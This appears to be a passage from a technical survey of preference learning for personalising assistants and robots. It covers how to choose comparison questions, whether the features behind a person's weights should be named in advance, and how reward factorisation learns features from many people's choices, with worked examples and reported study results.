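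Most comparisons give far less than 1 bit of information. With the three candidate vectors from the worked example (brevity only, balanced and warmth only), equal priors and β = 2, the most informative pair gives about 0.32 bits. In that pair, one answer scores 1 point higher on brevity and 1 point lower on warmth. Two answers with random feature scores between 0 and 1 give about 0.03 bits on average. If one answer scores half a point higher on both features, the pair gives no information, because the person has a 73% chance of picking that answer under all three vectors.

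### Volume removal

A natural strategy is to ask the question that halves the remaining possibilities, as in a guessing game. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues proposed a rule of this kind for robots, called *volume removal*. It measures how much the total probability shrinks when the system multiplies its prior by the likelihood of an answer, before normalizing, and picks the question with the largest expected shrinkage:

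Volume removed = Σ P(q) × (1 − P(q))

The sum runs over the possible answers q, and P(q) is the probability the system currently assigns to each one. For two options, the score peaks at 0.5, when both answers are equally likely.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) proved in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that two identical options also reach this maximum. Every weight vector gives each option a 50% chance of being chosen, so either answer halves the probability of every vector. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 then restores the prior, so the system learns nothing from the answer.

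Nearly identical options cause a similar problem. In an example from the same paper, a self-driving car's passenger is known to want to merge at somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1 could halve that range, but few passengers could tell the difference.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the question with the highest *information gain*, the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights:

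Information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, and E is the average over the possible weight vectors. The first term measures how uncertain the system's prediction of the answer is. The second measures how uncertain that prediction would still be if the weights were known, which reflects how hard the person would find the choice. A good question therefore has an answer that is hard to predict but easy for the person to give.

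In the running example, the system is completely unsure which answer the person will pick from the best pair, so the first term is 1 bit. A person who cares only about brevity, or only about warmth, picks the expected answer 88% of the time, which leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty. A person with balanced weights picks at random, which leaves 1 bit. The average is 0.68 bits, so the gain is 0.32 bits. If the two answers in a pair are identical, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero.

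| Difference in brevity and warmth | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.50 | 0.32 bits |
| (0.2, −0.2) | 0.50 | 0.02 bits |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.39 | 0 bits |
| (0, 0), identical answers | 0.50 | 0 bits |

In 2020, Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated control tasks, including highway driving and tossing an object into a basket. Over 100 runs of each task, the estimates approached the true weights faster with information gain on all four tasks. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes with information gain, especially on the early questions.

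The researchers then tested the rules on 15 people in two of the simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot arm. In each task, people answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported fewer information-gain pairs they could not tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour the system learned from information gain. The researchers had asked everyone to rank the features beforehand to encourage consistent answers, so the study is weaker evidence about people who have not yet worked out what they want.

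Both rules look only one question ahead, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. Bıyık and colleagues showed that a system should learn from any demonstrations it has before it starts choosing questions, since it can then ask about what the demonstrations left unclear. In three simulated tasks, 10 questions after a single demonstration were as good as 20 to 35 questions without one. But with the simulated robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, the system learned more slowly after three demonstrations than after one.

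### Whether the exact weights matter

Choosing questions by information gain favors those that tell weight vectors apart, even when the difference has no practical effect. Suppose the assistant can send only the terse checklist or the longer, warmer answer about the job interview, and the user's two weights sum to 1. The checklist is better for anyone whose weight on brevity is above 0.54. If the assistant already knows that the weight is between 0.6 and 0.9, narrowing the range further cannot improve its choice, but would still count as information gain.

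Wilde, Kulić and Smith make this objection for robots in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020). They sampled 3,000 random weight vectors in a driving simulation and compared them with a user's true weights. The errors in the weights varied smoothly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values, because many different weight vectors produce nearly the same driving.

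Their alternative uses *regret*, which measures how much worse a path is for a person than the best path available. If A is the best path under weights w_A, its regret under another vector w_B is

R(A, w_B) = cost of A under w_B / lowest possible cost under w_B

The system gives each pair of candidate vectors, with their best paths A and B, the score

P(w_A) × P(w_B) × [R(A, w_B) + R(B, w_A)]

and shows the person the two paths from the highest-scoring pair. It thus asks about two plausible descriptions of the person when acting on the wrong one would be most costly.

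Wilde and colleagues compared this rule with information gain over 10 questions and 200 simulated runs per task. With four driving features, both rules led to equally good paths. With more features, the regret rule did better. In one task, a mobile robot had to cross a site with 18 areas that the user wanted it to use or avoid, which made 19 weights including one for travel time. With the regret rule, nearly every run found the best path within five questions. With information gain, paths were still about 15% worse than the best one on average after eight questions. The two rules estimated the weights equally badly. The regret questions were also at least as easy to answer. In the four-feature task, the simulated user had an average 94% chance of answering correctly, against 84% for information gain.

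However, weights that lead to the same behaviour in one situation may lead to different behaviour in another. Suppose the assistant can now also send the fairly short, fairly warm answer from the earlier example, which scores 0.7 on both features. The checklist used to be best for users with a weight of either 0.6 or 0.9 on brevity. Now the new answer is better for the user with a weight of 0.6, while the checklist is still best for the user with a weight of 0.9.

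In Wilde and colleagues' four-feature driving task, the quality of a path in the training scenario predicted the quality of paths in new traffic (a correlation of 0.92) much better than the error in the weights did (0.28). With their mobile robot, neither measure predicted performance on new routes, because each feature described only one part of the site. The regret rule therefore suits a system with a familiar, well-defined task. There is a stronger reason to estimate the weights accurately when a system is supposed to learn what someone values more generally.

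### Planning questions in advance

Choosing each question after the previous answer can be slow. In one study by Bıyık and colleagues, a robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained. Generating a batch in advance saves time, but *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) explains that taking the highest-scoring questions produces near-duplicates, most of which are redundant once the person has answered one. In the running example, these questions would all trade brevity against warmth.

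The usual way to avoid redundant questions in a batch is to start with a larger set of high-scoring questions and pick a varied subset. *Successive elimination* repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the less informative one. A *determinantal point process* is a probability distribution that favours sets of questions that are informative and different from each other. Even a varied batch usually requires more questions in total than choosing them one at a time, because earlier answers can't guide the choice of later questions in the batch.

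*Optimal experimental design*, a branch of statistics, plans measurements so that the resulting data will be as informative as possible. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, use it to learn a person's taste in images. They rely on *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the answers depend on the weights. Because this depends on the weights the system is trying to learn, they assume that the person is equally likely to pick any of the K options. The information from one question then becomes

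(1/K) Σ φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ − φ̄φ̄ᵀ

where φ̄ is the average of the options' feature vectors. This matrix is the covariance of the features, so it is zero for identical options and grows as the options become more varied. Adding up the matrices for all the planned questions shows which combinations of weights the plan would leave uncertain. The method searches for the plan that minimizes the expected error, and for prompts built from a fixed vocabulary, it provably converges to the best plan under this approximation.

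In the experiment, the system built image prompts by adding six design terms one at a time. After each term, the user picked the best of four images, which can provide up to 2 bits of information. GPT-4.1-mini simulated users with ten different tastes, such as watercolour and cyberpunk. After 10 to 50 rounds of six choices, the estimated weights predicted about 60% of new choices, compared with 25% for guessing. Random questions did worse when there were fewer rounds. Even the shortest version required 60 choices, which is a lot to ask of a real user.

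The rules above usually search a large set of candidate pairs, such as the 500,000 that Bıyık and colleagues used. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the ideal pair directly. Their model represents a person as a point in the space of items and assumes that people prefer items close to that point. It also assumes that answers are unreliable when two items are nearly identical or so different that the person has no common basis for comparison.

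Under this model, the best two items lie on opposite sides of the current estimate of the person's position, in the direction where the estimate is most uncertain. The distance between them is moderate and shrinks as the posterior narrows. If the system cannot create these items, it uses a suitable pair from an existing collection.

Nadagouda and colleagues tested this approach on the recorded choices of three people who had each compared between 837 and 1,874 pairs of Reddit summaries. The approach predicted their preferences about as well as a search through every pair, and it selected each question much faster. This supports the claim about speed, but the experiment did not test the assumption that people answer unreliably when items are very different.

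### Learning across successive users

In a chatbot, the two options are often two attempts at answering a real request, so a badly chosen question also gives the user a bad answer. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, include this cost in an October 2026 study of a simulated tutor. For each question from a student, the system shows answers in two of six teaching styles, such as a rigorous proof or a worked example, and the student picks one. The regret for that question is

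2 × U(best answer) − U(first answer) − U(second answer)

where U is how much the student values an answer. Students arrive one after another and ask 24 questions each. The system starts with no preference data. Its method, CODuel, learns how weights vary among earlier students and uses this as the prior for the next one. It then updates the estimate after every pick.

The table shows results for three groups of 350 arrivals. Some regret is unavoidable because the system must show two different answers. The scores show how much of the remaining regret each method removes, compared with showing random pairs.

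| | Eight new student profiles | Students with mixed traits | Mixed traits plus quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODuel without learning from other students | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| Best competing method | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Best fixed weights for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Most of the improvement came from the prior, the initial guess about the student. CODuel also looks ahead, showing a worse pair now if the student's pick is likely to improve later answers. In development tests, looking ahead reduced regret by only 0.5% compared with always showing the pair that seemed best at the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. In sessions this short, a good prior seems to matter more than the choice of question.

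A prior learned from other people can also mislead. CODuel therefore uses this prior only while it predicts students' picks better than learning about each student separately does. In a simulated population with no shared pattern of preferences, regret without this safeguard was 13% higher than with separate learning.

A language model played all the students. Puech and colleagues checked its picks on 204 comparisons against those made by two of the paper's authors. The model's picks matched theirs 74% and 73% of the time, while the two authors agreed with each other 70% of the time. This makes the simulated picks plausible, but it does not show that real students would be more satisfied or learn more.

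### What answering costs people

An informative question can still be unpleasant to answer. One participant in the robot-arm study, which used volume removal, found it hard to tell what the questions were meant to establish. Bıyık and colleagues also cite later research suggesting that information-gain questions, though easy to answer, can make people think the robot has not understood something it has learned.

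They propose subtracting a penalty from each question's information gain and stopping when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.05 bits per question, the assistant in the running example would ask about the pair worth 0.32 bits but not the one worth 0.02. They prove that once no single question gains more than its penalty, no fixed list of further questions would gain more than its total penalty on average. The penalty could reflect the time an answer takes or how many similar questions the person has already seen. But they tested the rule only on simulated users and did not measure how quickly people tire, so a designer would still have to find a realistic penalty.

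People can also find it frustrating to choose between options that seem equally good. Bıyık and colleagues let users answer "About Equal", using a number δ for the smallest difference a person notices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − β[w·φ(A) − w·φ(B)]))

The formula for B is the same with A and B swapped, and "About Equal" gets the remaining probability. With δ = 1, a person who values both options equally answers "About Equal" 46% of the time. In the running example, this answer suggests balanced weights, and offering it raises the information gain of the best pair from 0.32 to 0.39 bits. In simulations, the extra option reduced wrong answers under both volume removal and information gain. Participants in the study comparing these two rules had to choose A or B.

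## The case for naming the features in advance

The most direct way to define the hypothesis space is for people to write down the features and leave only the weights to infer. In the running example, a designer chose brevity and warmth as the features of an answer, so Ana knows what her weight of 0.8 on brevity means. If the weight reflects only her habit of reading on a phone while commuting, she can change it. She could not do this with a weight on a feature that an algorithm found and nobody named.

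Naming the features in advance also lets an assistant learn Ana's weights from her choices alone, without data from other users. It leaves few numbers to learn, one per feature, so the approach suits people who answer only a handful of questions.

### Decision analysis, market research and driving robots

Decision analysts worked with named features long before machine learning adopted them. *Multi-attribute utility theory*, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 textbook, gives each option a score on several attributes and adds up the weighted scores:

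u(x) = k₁u₁(x₁) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

The function uᵢ converts the level of attribute i, such as a travel time, into a score from 0 to 1, and kᵢ is the attribute's weight. An analyst finds both by asking the decision-maker about trade-offs. The theory also includes a condition for when the weighted scores can be added. Suppose a traveller is offered two coin tosses. The first gives either a cheap, fast trip or an expensive, slow one, and the second gives either a cheap, slow trip or an expensive, fast one. Both tosses give the same chance of a cheap trip and the same chance of a fast one, so the sum describes the traveller correctly only if they are indifferent between the two. Someone who dreads paying a lot for a slow trip would prefer the second toss, and the sum would not describe them correctly.

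Market researchers developed *conjoint analysis* in the 1970s to infer the weights from choices. Respondents rank product descriptions that vary in price, size and other attributes, or choose between them, and the analyst estimates how much each attribute level contributes to a product's appeal. Marriott used the method in the 1980s to design its Courtyard hotels.

Inverse reinforcement learning adopted the same structure. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng assumed that a demonstrator's reward was a weighted sum of known features, and looked for behaviour with the same average feature totals as the demonstrations. A program that matches these totals earns the same reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng also bounded the number of demonstrations needed. In their driving simulator, the program learned several driving styles from short demonstrations, including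 one that involved deliberately hitting other cars. Later robots learned how close a person wanted a robot arm to pass to a laptop or a table, again using features that the designers had listed.

### Human values as named rewards

*Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) applies this structure to what people ordinarily call values. It gives each value a label, such as sustainability, and a function that measures how well an outcome promotes it. These functions are the features, and a person's *value system* is the ranking of outcomes produced by weighting them.

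In their example, a driver chooses between a congested route through the city centre and a motorway. The centre scores −1.8 on efficiency (measured by travel time) and −2.0 on sustainability (measured by fuel use), while the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1 values the centre at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4. This driver therefore takes the motorway, even though it is slower and efficiency has twice the weight, because it saves enough fuel to compensate.

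The weights also depend on the units of the features. If the efficiency scores were converted from hours to minutes, the weight would have to fall from 2 to 0.033 to produce the same choices. People can therefore interpret their weights only if they know the scale of each feature.

The method learns in two stages. In the first, experts judge which of two trips is better on a single value, such as sustainability, and a neural network learns a reward function for that value. In the second, the system observes which trips a particular person takes and estimates how much weight that person gives each value. A user who disagrees with the result can then say whether the problem is the definition of sustainability or the weight the system gives it.

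Naming the features in advance works only if everybody means roughly the same thing by each label. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. A companion paper by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a measure called *coherence*, the average share of comparisons on which the common definition of a value agrees with individuals' own judgments. Low coherence would suggest that one label covers two features. The paper keeps one set of definitions for everybody but sorts people into groups, each with its own weights. It looks for groups that differ clearly from each other and whose weights still predict their members' preferences.

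The first paper tested the method on simulated people. In a firefighting task with two values, professionalism and proximity, it recovered the weights almost exactly. It was less accurate in a road network modelled on Shanghai's, where the values were sustainability, comfort and efficiency. For one driver whose true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, it inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The inferred weights still ranked 95% of random pairs of routes correctly, because roads that save time also tend to save fuel. But anyone reading them would conclude that the driver cared somewhat about sustainability, when its true weight was zero.

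### Bayesian Pairwise Merging step by step

Bayesian Pairwise Merging (September 2026) is the most complete recent version of this approach. Shen and colleagues use it to blend specialised language models in proportion to a person's weights.

The first step is to build a library of specialised models that everyone shares. The researchers chose 29 reward features for summaries of radiology reports, 21 for image captions and 16 for stories, including length, coherence, imagery and dialogue quality. For each feature, they fine-tuned a copy of a small base model to score well on that feature alone.

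A person then compares pairs of outputs. The program scores both outputs on every feature, rescales the scores to have comparable spreads, and subtracts one set from the other. It then divides each difference by the largest absolute difference, so 0.6, −1.2 and 0.3 become 0.5, −1 and 0.25. This keeps the direction of the difference but discards its size, so a pair of nearly identical stories counts as much as a pair of very different ones.

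The prior on the weights is a *Dirichlet distribution*, which covers all lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. It gives every feature the same expected weight, and a parameter, s, controls how evenly the weights tend to be spread. At s = 1, every permitted list is equally likely. Smaller values favour lists in which a few features have most of the weight. Shen and colleagues set s to about 0.2 for summaries, 0.25 for captions and 1 for stories before looking at anyone's choices.

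The program uses the Bradley–Terry model as its likelihood and estimates choice consistency, β, along with the weights. It can estimate β separately because the weights must sum to 1, which fixes their scale. Fixing β at 1 would have kept every predicted probability between 27% and 73%, which is too narrow a range for people with firm tastes.

The program draws 8,000 samples from the joint posterior of the weights and β, averages the sampled weights, and merges the specialised models in those proportions. A person who has made no choices gets an equal merge, and each new set of choices requires only another round of sampling and merging.

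Language models played the users, in roles such as a ward clinician who dislikes omissions and an emergency doctor who wants the urgent finding first. The table shows how often these personas preferred the personalised model after 100 comparisons.

| | Features | Against an equal merge | The same, counting undecided pairs as half | Against weights from maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology summaries | 29 | 91.7% | 76.5% | 28.4% |
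| Image captions | 21 | 77.1% | 71.9% | 44.7% |
| Stories | 16 | 64.3% | 58.6% | 43.4% |

The first and last percentage columns exclude ties and pairs where the persona's verdict changed when the order of the outputs was swapped. The researchers also removed such pairs from the 100 comparisons, so the method learned from clearer and more consistent choices than most people would make.

The inferred weights seem to capture differences in taste. After 500 comparisons, the posterior for a literary editor favoured imagery, elegant prose and showing rather than telling, while the one for a children's librarian favoured coherence and plain writing. In a small human test, one of the paper's authors chose captions first as the editor of a children's picture book and then as a magazine editor. On new images, the author preferred the picture-book model's captions by 89 to 5 in the first role and the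 magazine model's by 93 to 3 in the second. The author knew the hypothesis but not which model had written each caption.

The results comparing the posterior mean with maximum likelihood are harder to reconcile with the case for the posterior mean. On all three tasks, after both 100 and 500 comparisons, the personas preferred models merged with maximum-likelihood weights to those merged with posterior-mean weights, so the posterior mean's greater stability did not produce better outputs.

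Part of the problem may be the assumption that blending models in proportion to a person's weights gives that person the best model. The researchers tested a related claim on captions by comparing each personalised merge with 42 other models: the 21 specialised models, 20 random merges and the equal merge. In 125 of 126 cases, one of the specialised models scored higher on the person's inferred reward than the personalised merge. Good weights therefore do not guarantee the best merge, even by the method's own measure of reward.

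But on radiology summaries, picking the model with the highest inferred reward produced far worse results than merging, judged by the personas' preferences. The weights were also useful without merging. When the researchers trained new summary models with the inferred weights as the reward, the ward clinician preferred the new summaries to those from a model trained with equal weights in 98% of decided contests, and the emergency doctor did in 85%.

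Naming the features can make the results worse. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned another model directly on each persona's choices, without using features. After 100 comparisons, the personas preferred the fine-tuned model to the merged model in 62% of decided contests on summaries, 92% on captions and 64% on stories. After 500, the merged model was ahead on summaries and roughly level on stories, but still far behind on captions. However, the merged model needs no training run for each person, and it comes with weights that people can inspect.

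It is less clear how much a person could learn from those weights. The 90% posterior intervals were reliable in simulations with 10 or 25 comparisons, but intervals based on the prior alone did equally well and were slightly narrower. Even in tests with up to 100 comparisons, the posterior intervals for the weights were on average 92% to 100% as wide as the prior ones. The posterior intervals were also sensitive to the prior, and doubling s in the fitted model reduced their coverage to between 71% and 77%. A user who inspected 29 weights after 25 choices would mostly see the designer's initial assumptions.

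Some of the features are also hard to interpret. Ten of the 29 summary features measure textual similarity to a reference report, including four versions of BLEU, which counts matching sequences of words. We can hardly expect a radiologist to dispute a weight on one version of BLEU rather than another. Naming a feature helps a person understand its weight only if the name refers to something they care about.

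### Features proposed by a language model

A language model can write the list of features, which is laborious to do by hand. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o a questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with several possible answers, and asked it for features that distinguish the answers. The model was not given anyone's choices. It produced 20 features, each with a description and a meaning for the lowest and highest scores. For humour, the scale runs from completely serious to highly playful.

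A smaller language model then scores every answer from 1 to 5 on each feature. When the model splits its probability between two scores, the method takes their average, weighted by probability. The method learns only the 20 weights from the user, fitting them by maximum likelihood with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that handles more than two options.

Thonet and colleagues compared this with training an entire neural network as a reward model for each user. In one test, 10 fantasy characters chose between three actions. The 20 weights, fitted to 64 choices, predicted 69% of new choices, while the neural networks reached at most 64%. In the other test, 8 users chose between four explanations. The weights predicted 75% of new choices after being fitted to 50, and were nearly as accurate after only 16. The networks reached at most 72%. In both tests, the networks fitted the choices they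 were trained on almost perfectly. Fitting the weights for all 8 users took about 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while training the networks took about 50 minutes on a specialised chip.

These tests favour short lists of features because GPT-4o made the choices for every user, and the researchers had defined the 8 users by just three traits: level of expertise, amount of detail and tone. Thonet and colleagues acknowledge that real tastes may not reduce to a few such scales. Still, the tests show that when a short list fits, a system can learn the weights from a realistic number of answers without anyone else's data.

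### Known features, imperfect weights

*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports an image-generation test with five simulated users, each assigned weights on five features: how well an image matches its prompt, its aesthetic quality, its colourfulness, and the outputs of two models trained to predict which images people prefer. The users always chose the image with the higher weighted score. The program was given all five features and 100 comparisons from each user.

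It predicted about 90% of new choices, compared with 77% to 82% for the best single feature. The inferred weights were less accurate. Their *cosine similarity* to the true weights, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, ranged from 0.87 to 0.99. One user's true and inferred weights show what a similarity of 0.88 can look like.

| | Prompt match | Aesthetics | Colour | First preference model | Second preference model |
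|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Inferred weights | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

The inferred weights suggest that this user does not care about aesthetics and relies mainly on the second preference model. The weights probably came out this way because the features overlap, as fuel and time do on the Shanghai roads. A model of which images people prefer already accounts for how attractive the images are, so some of the weight that belongs on aesthetics can end up on that model instead. This has little effect on predicting choices, but it is a bigger problem for the claim that people can read and correct their own weights, since this user would have to correct an error that barely affects the images they receive.

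### Who writes the list

The main objection to this approach is that somebody has to know the right features. One of the simulated readers in Shen and colleagues' paper prefers stories in which wrongdoers make amends to stories in which they are punished. None of the 16 story features measures this. When a feature is missing, a system can explain the person's choices only with the features it has, so the resulting weights may be misleading.

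A very long list creates a different problem. Bai and colleagues started with a published collection of about 500 visual attributes, but thought this was far too many weights to estimate from one person's choices. For their experiments with real users, they compressed the attributes into 50 dimensions, which no longer correspond to single named attributes.

Defenders of named features reply that identifying the features is a separate task with its own methods. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume this has been done before their method begins, and point to interviews with the people affected, experiments and analysis of texts as ways to do it. Thonet and colleagues accept that designers can't generally assume the features are known and that hiring an expert to identify them is costly, so they use a language model. They also argue that an explicit list lets users see which features influence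 the assistant and opt out of any they dislike.

An explicit list is also easy to extend. If readers complain that the system ignores how stories treat wrongdoing, a designer can add a feature for it, score the old stories again and refit the weights in seconds. In Bayesian Pairwise Merging, the designer would also have to train another specialised model.

This reply is convincing for flights, hotels or the style of an answer, where people know from long experience what matters and can say what is missing. It is weaker for values that people seldom put into words. A user reading a list of 16 features can easily object to one of them, but may not notice that another is missing.

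## The case for learning the features from many people's choices

A reader's choices can reflect a feature that she may not notice is missing from a list. Suppose she and a few thousand other people choose between pairs of stories. Those who like wrongdoers to make amends will tend to pick the same stories, even if none of them could explain why. A program can look for such patterns of disagreement and turn each one into a feature. To describe a newcomer's values, it then only has to learn a short vector of weights on those features.

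Barreto and colleagues favour learning the features from many people's choices because people can easily say which of two answers they prefer, but often can't fully explain why. In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to letting a system's designer decide how many features there are and what they measure. They argue that people's preferences are more complex than any such list, especially on subjective matters.

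### A table of people and comparisons

People's preferences can be arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers. Each cell contains that person's reward for the first answer minus their reward for the second, so a positive number means they prefer the first.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
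| Carla | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Dev (new) | 0.9 | 0.3 | ? | ? |

In every complete row, the gap for pair 3 is the gap for pair 1 minus the gap for pair 2. The gap for pair 4 is twice the gap for pair 2 minus the gap for pair 1. Two numbers per person are therefore enough to reproduce the whole table, which is the product of two smaller ones:

gaps (people × pairs) = W (people × features) × Φ (features × pairs)

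The rows of W are the weight vectors, such as (0.8, 0.2) for Ana, and the rows of Φ are the feature differences, (1, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 1, −1, 2). Ana's gap for pair 4 is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4. Dev's first two gaps give him the weights (0.9, 0.3), which predict gaps of 0.6 and −0.3 for the pairs he has not seen. The program's input did not identify the two features as brevity and warmth.

*Reward factorization* means learning W and Φ together. It greatly reduces the data needed when the table is large. A table of 1,000 people and 10,000 pairs has 10 million cells, but with two features, 22,000 numbers describe it.

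In practice, the data contain picks instead of gaps, and most cells are empty. The program therefore searches for the weights and features that make the observed picks most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. Recommender systems use a similar method to predict which films a customer will like from other customers' ratings. For a chatbot, every new answer would need a new column, so researchers replace Φ with a neural network that computes the features of any answer.

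### Three versions of reward factorization

Three research groups independently proposed almost the same design in 2025. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts with an existing reward model that represents each answer as 4,096 numbers. It leaves this model unchanged and learns a linear map from these numbers to a few features, and a weight vector for each person in the training data. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. For a new person, it keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, by maximum likelihood.

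The table shows how often LoRe predicted newcomers' choices correctly, compared with a shared reward model trained on the same data.

| | Newcomers | Comparisons from each | Shared model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 1,000 | 9 | 86% | 93% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 | 50 | 64% | 67% |
| PRISM conversations | 643 | about 4 | 61% | 71% |

The simulated users suit LoRe because each one scores answers by a weighted average of ten reward models, which is the form LoRe assumes. The choices in the other two rows come from real people. The gain on Reddit summaries may be small because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the annotators followed a strict rubric, which makes their choices more alike and leaves less disagreement to learn from.

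*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called PReF, which focuses on making training reliable and asking new users good questions. Training is difficult because each gap is the product of unknown weights and unknown features, so training can settle on many different solutions depending on where it starts. PReF finds a starting point with *singular value decomposition*, a standard way to approximate a large table by the product of two narrow ones. It decomposes the table of raw picks, trains a network to reproduce the resulting features, and then adjusts the network and the weights together to fit the picks better. Without this starting point, results varied much more between training runs, particularly for new users.

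This method needs many people to judge the same pairs, unless a network can carry over what it learns from one pair to another. Existing datasets rarely have this overlap. In PRISM, participants mostly judged answers from their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model play PRISM participants, with 50 simulated people judging each pair. LoRe worked with the original PRISM choices despite their limited overlap.

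For a newcomer, PReF finds the combination of weights that is most uncertain, generates two answers that differ in that combination, and has the newcomer choose between them. It needs about 10 to 20 such comparisons. In one test, 15 comparisons selected this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. A separate reward model trained on one person's choices alone needed over 500 comparisons to reach its full performance.

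Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on volunteers (they report 28 in one place and 25 in another). Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of answers selected by PReF. In 15 more comparisons, they chose between an answer from GPT-4o and a version of it revised to suit their inferred weights. They preferred the revised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging after only 15 choices, but the volunteers never saw revisions made for somebody else's weights, so some of the gain could come from revision in general rather than from tailoring the answer to each person.

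Another test of PReF supports the claim that people struggle to list what matters to them. PRISM participants had written their own instructions for a chatbot. Answers that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised answers 62% of the time, while PReF's answers beat them 77% of the time after 5 choices and 80% after 10. However, a language model playing the participants made the choices and judged the answers, so the result still needs to be confirmed with the participants themselves.

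Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind call their version a *reward-feature model*. They replace the last layer of a small language model with several outputs, one per feature, and train the whole network along with the raters' weights. The training data must show which choices came from the same person, but it can identify each person by an anonymous number. The weights can be negative, unlike LoRe's.

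The model was tested on simulated people who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its proportion of adverbs. It received only their choices and had to learn its own features. The table shows its accuracy for 500 newcomers when it learned 32 features from 60 raters. A shared reward model was right 63% of the time.

| Comparisons from each newcomer | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
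|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 59% | 71% | 77% | 79% |

With five comparisons or fewer, the personalised model did worse than the shared one. But with about four comparisons per person, LoRe did better than a shared model. This may be because LoRe's weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, which rules out many extreme guesses. The simulated newcomers also differed on 13 independent properties, so a few choices revealed little about the rest of their tastes.

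Barreto and colleagues also fitted weights for newcomers using the 1,024 internal features of an ordinary shared reward model. After 10 comparisons, this was no more accurate than the shared model. They conclude that a model trained without knowing who made each choice does not learn features that capture disagreement. But LoRe extracts its features from the internal numbers of an existing reward model using only a linear map. This suggests that the existing model already contained much of the information, and that choices from many identified people helped to condense it into few enough features to fit weights for one newcomer.

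The researchers then replaced people with existing reward models, each of which reflects the average preferences of a group of real people. With 50 comparisons from the model standing in for the newcomer, the reward-feature model matched or outperformed the shared model in most cases. Group averages differ less than individuals do, so the advantage might be larger with real users, as the researchers expect.

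All three methods fit a single best weight vector for a newcomer, although PReF also estimates the uncertainty in that vector to choose questions. A system can instead keep a full posterior by borrowing from Bayesian REX, which Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced in 2020. They trained a reward network on ranked demonstrations of Atari games, froze everything except its last layer, and sampled the posterior over that layer's weights. Because the reward is linear in these weights, the program could add up the features of each demonstration once and reuse the totals for every candidate vector. They could then draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. They inferred one reward function, but the same calculation works for a newcomer's weights over features learned from many people.

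### More people or more choices from each

A company that wants to learn features has to decide how many people to recruit and how many choices to request from each. Barreto and colleagues proved a bound that helps with this decision. It limits how far a model's average error on the training data can differ from its average error across the whole population. If m raters each judge n pairs, then with probability 1 − δ the difference is at most

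(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V₁/n + V₂))], where g = ln(2/δ)

V₁ measures how much the model's error varies between comparisons by the same person, and V₂ measures how much the model's average error varies between people. Adding raters reduces the whole bound, but adding comparisons from the same raters reduces only the V₁ term.

For example, suppose that errors range from 0 to 1, V₁ and V₂ are both 0.05, and δ is 0.05.

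| Raters | Comparisons from each | Total comparisons | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.074 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.009 |

For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a different rater. Spreading 10,000 comparisons over 10,000 people instead of 100 reduces the bound by almost 90%. Collecting a hundred times as much data from the same 100 people barely changes it. In the simulations, newcomers' results also improved as the number of raters rose from 20 to 100.

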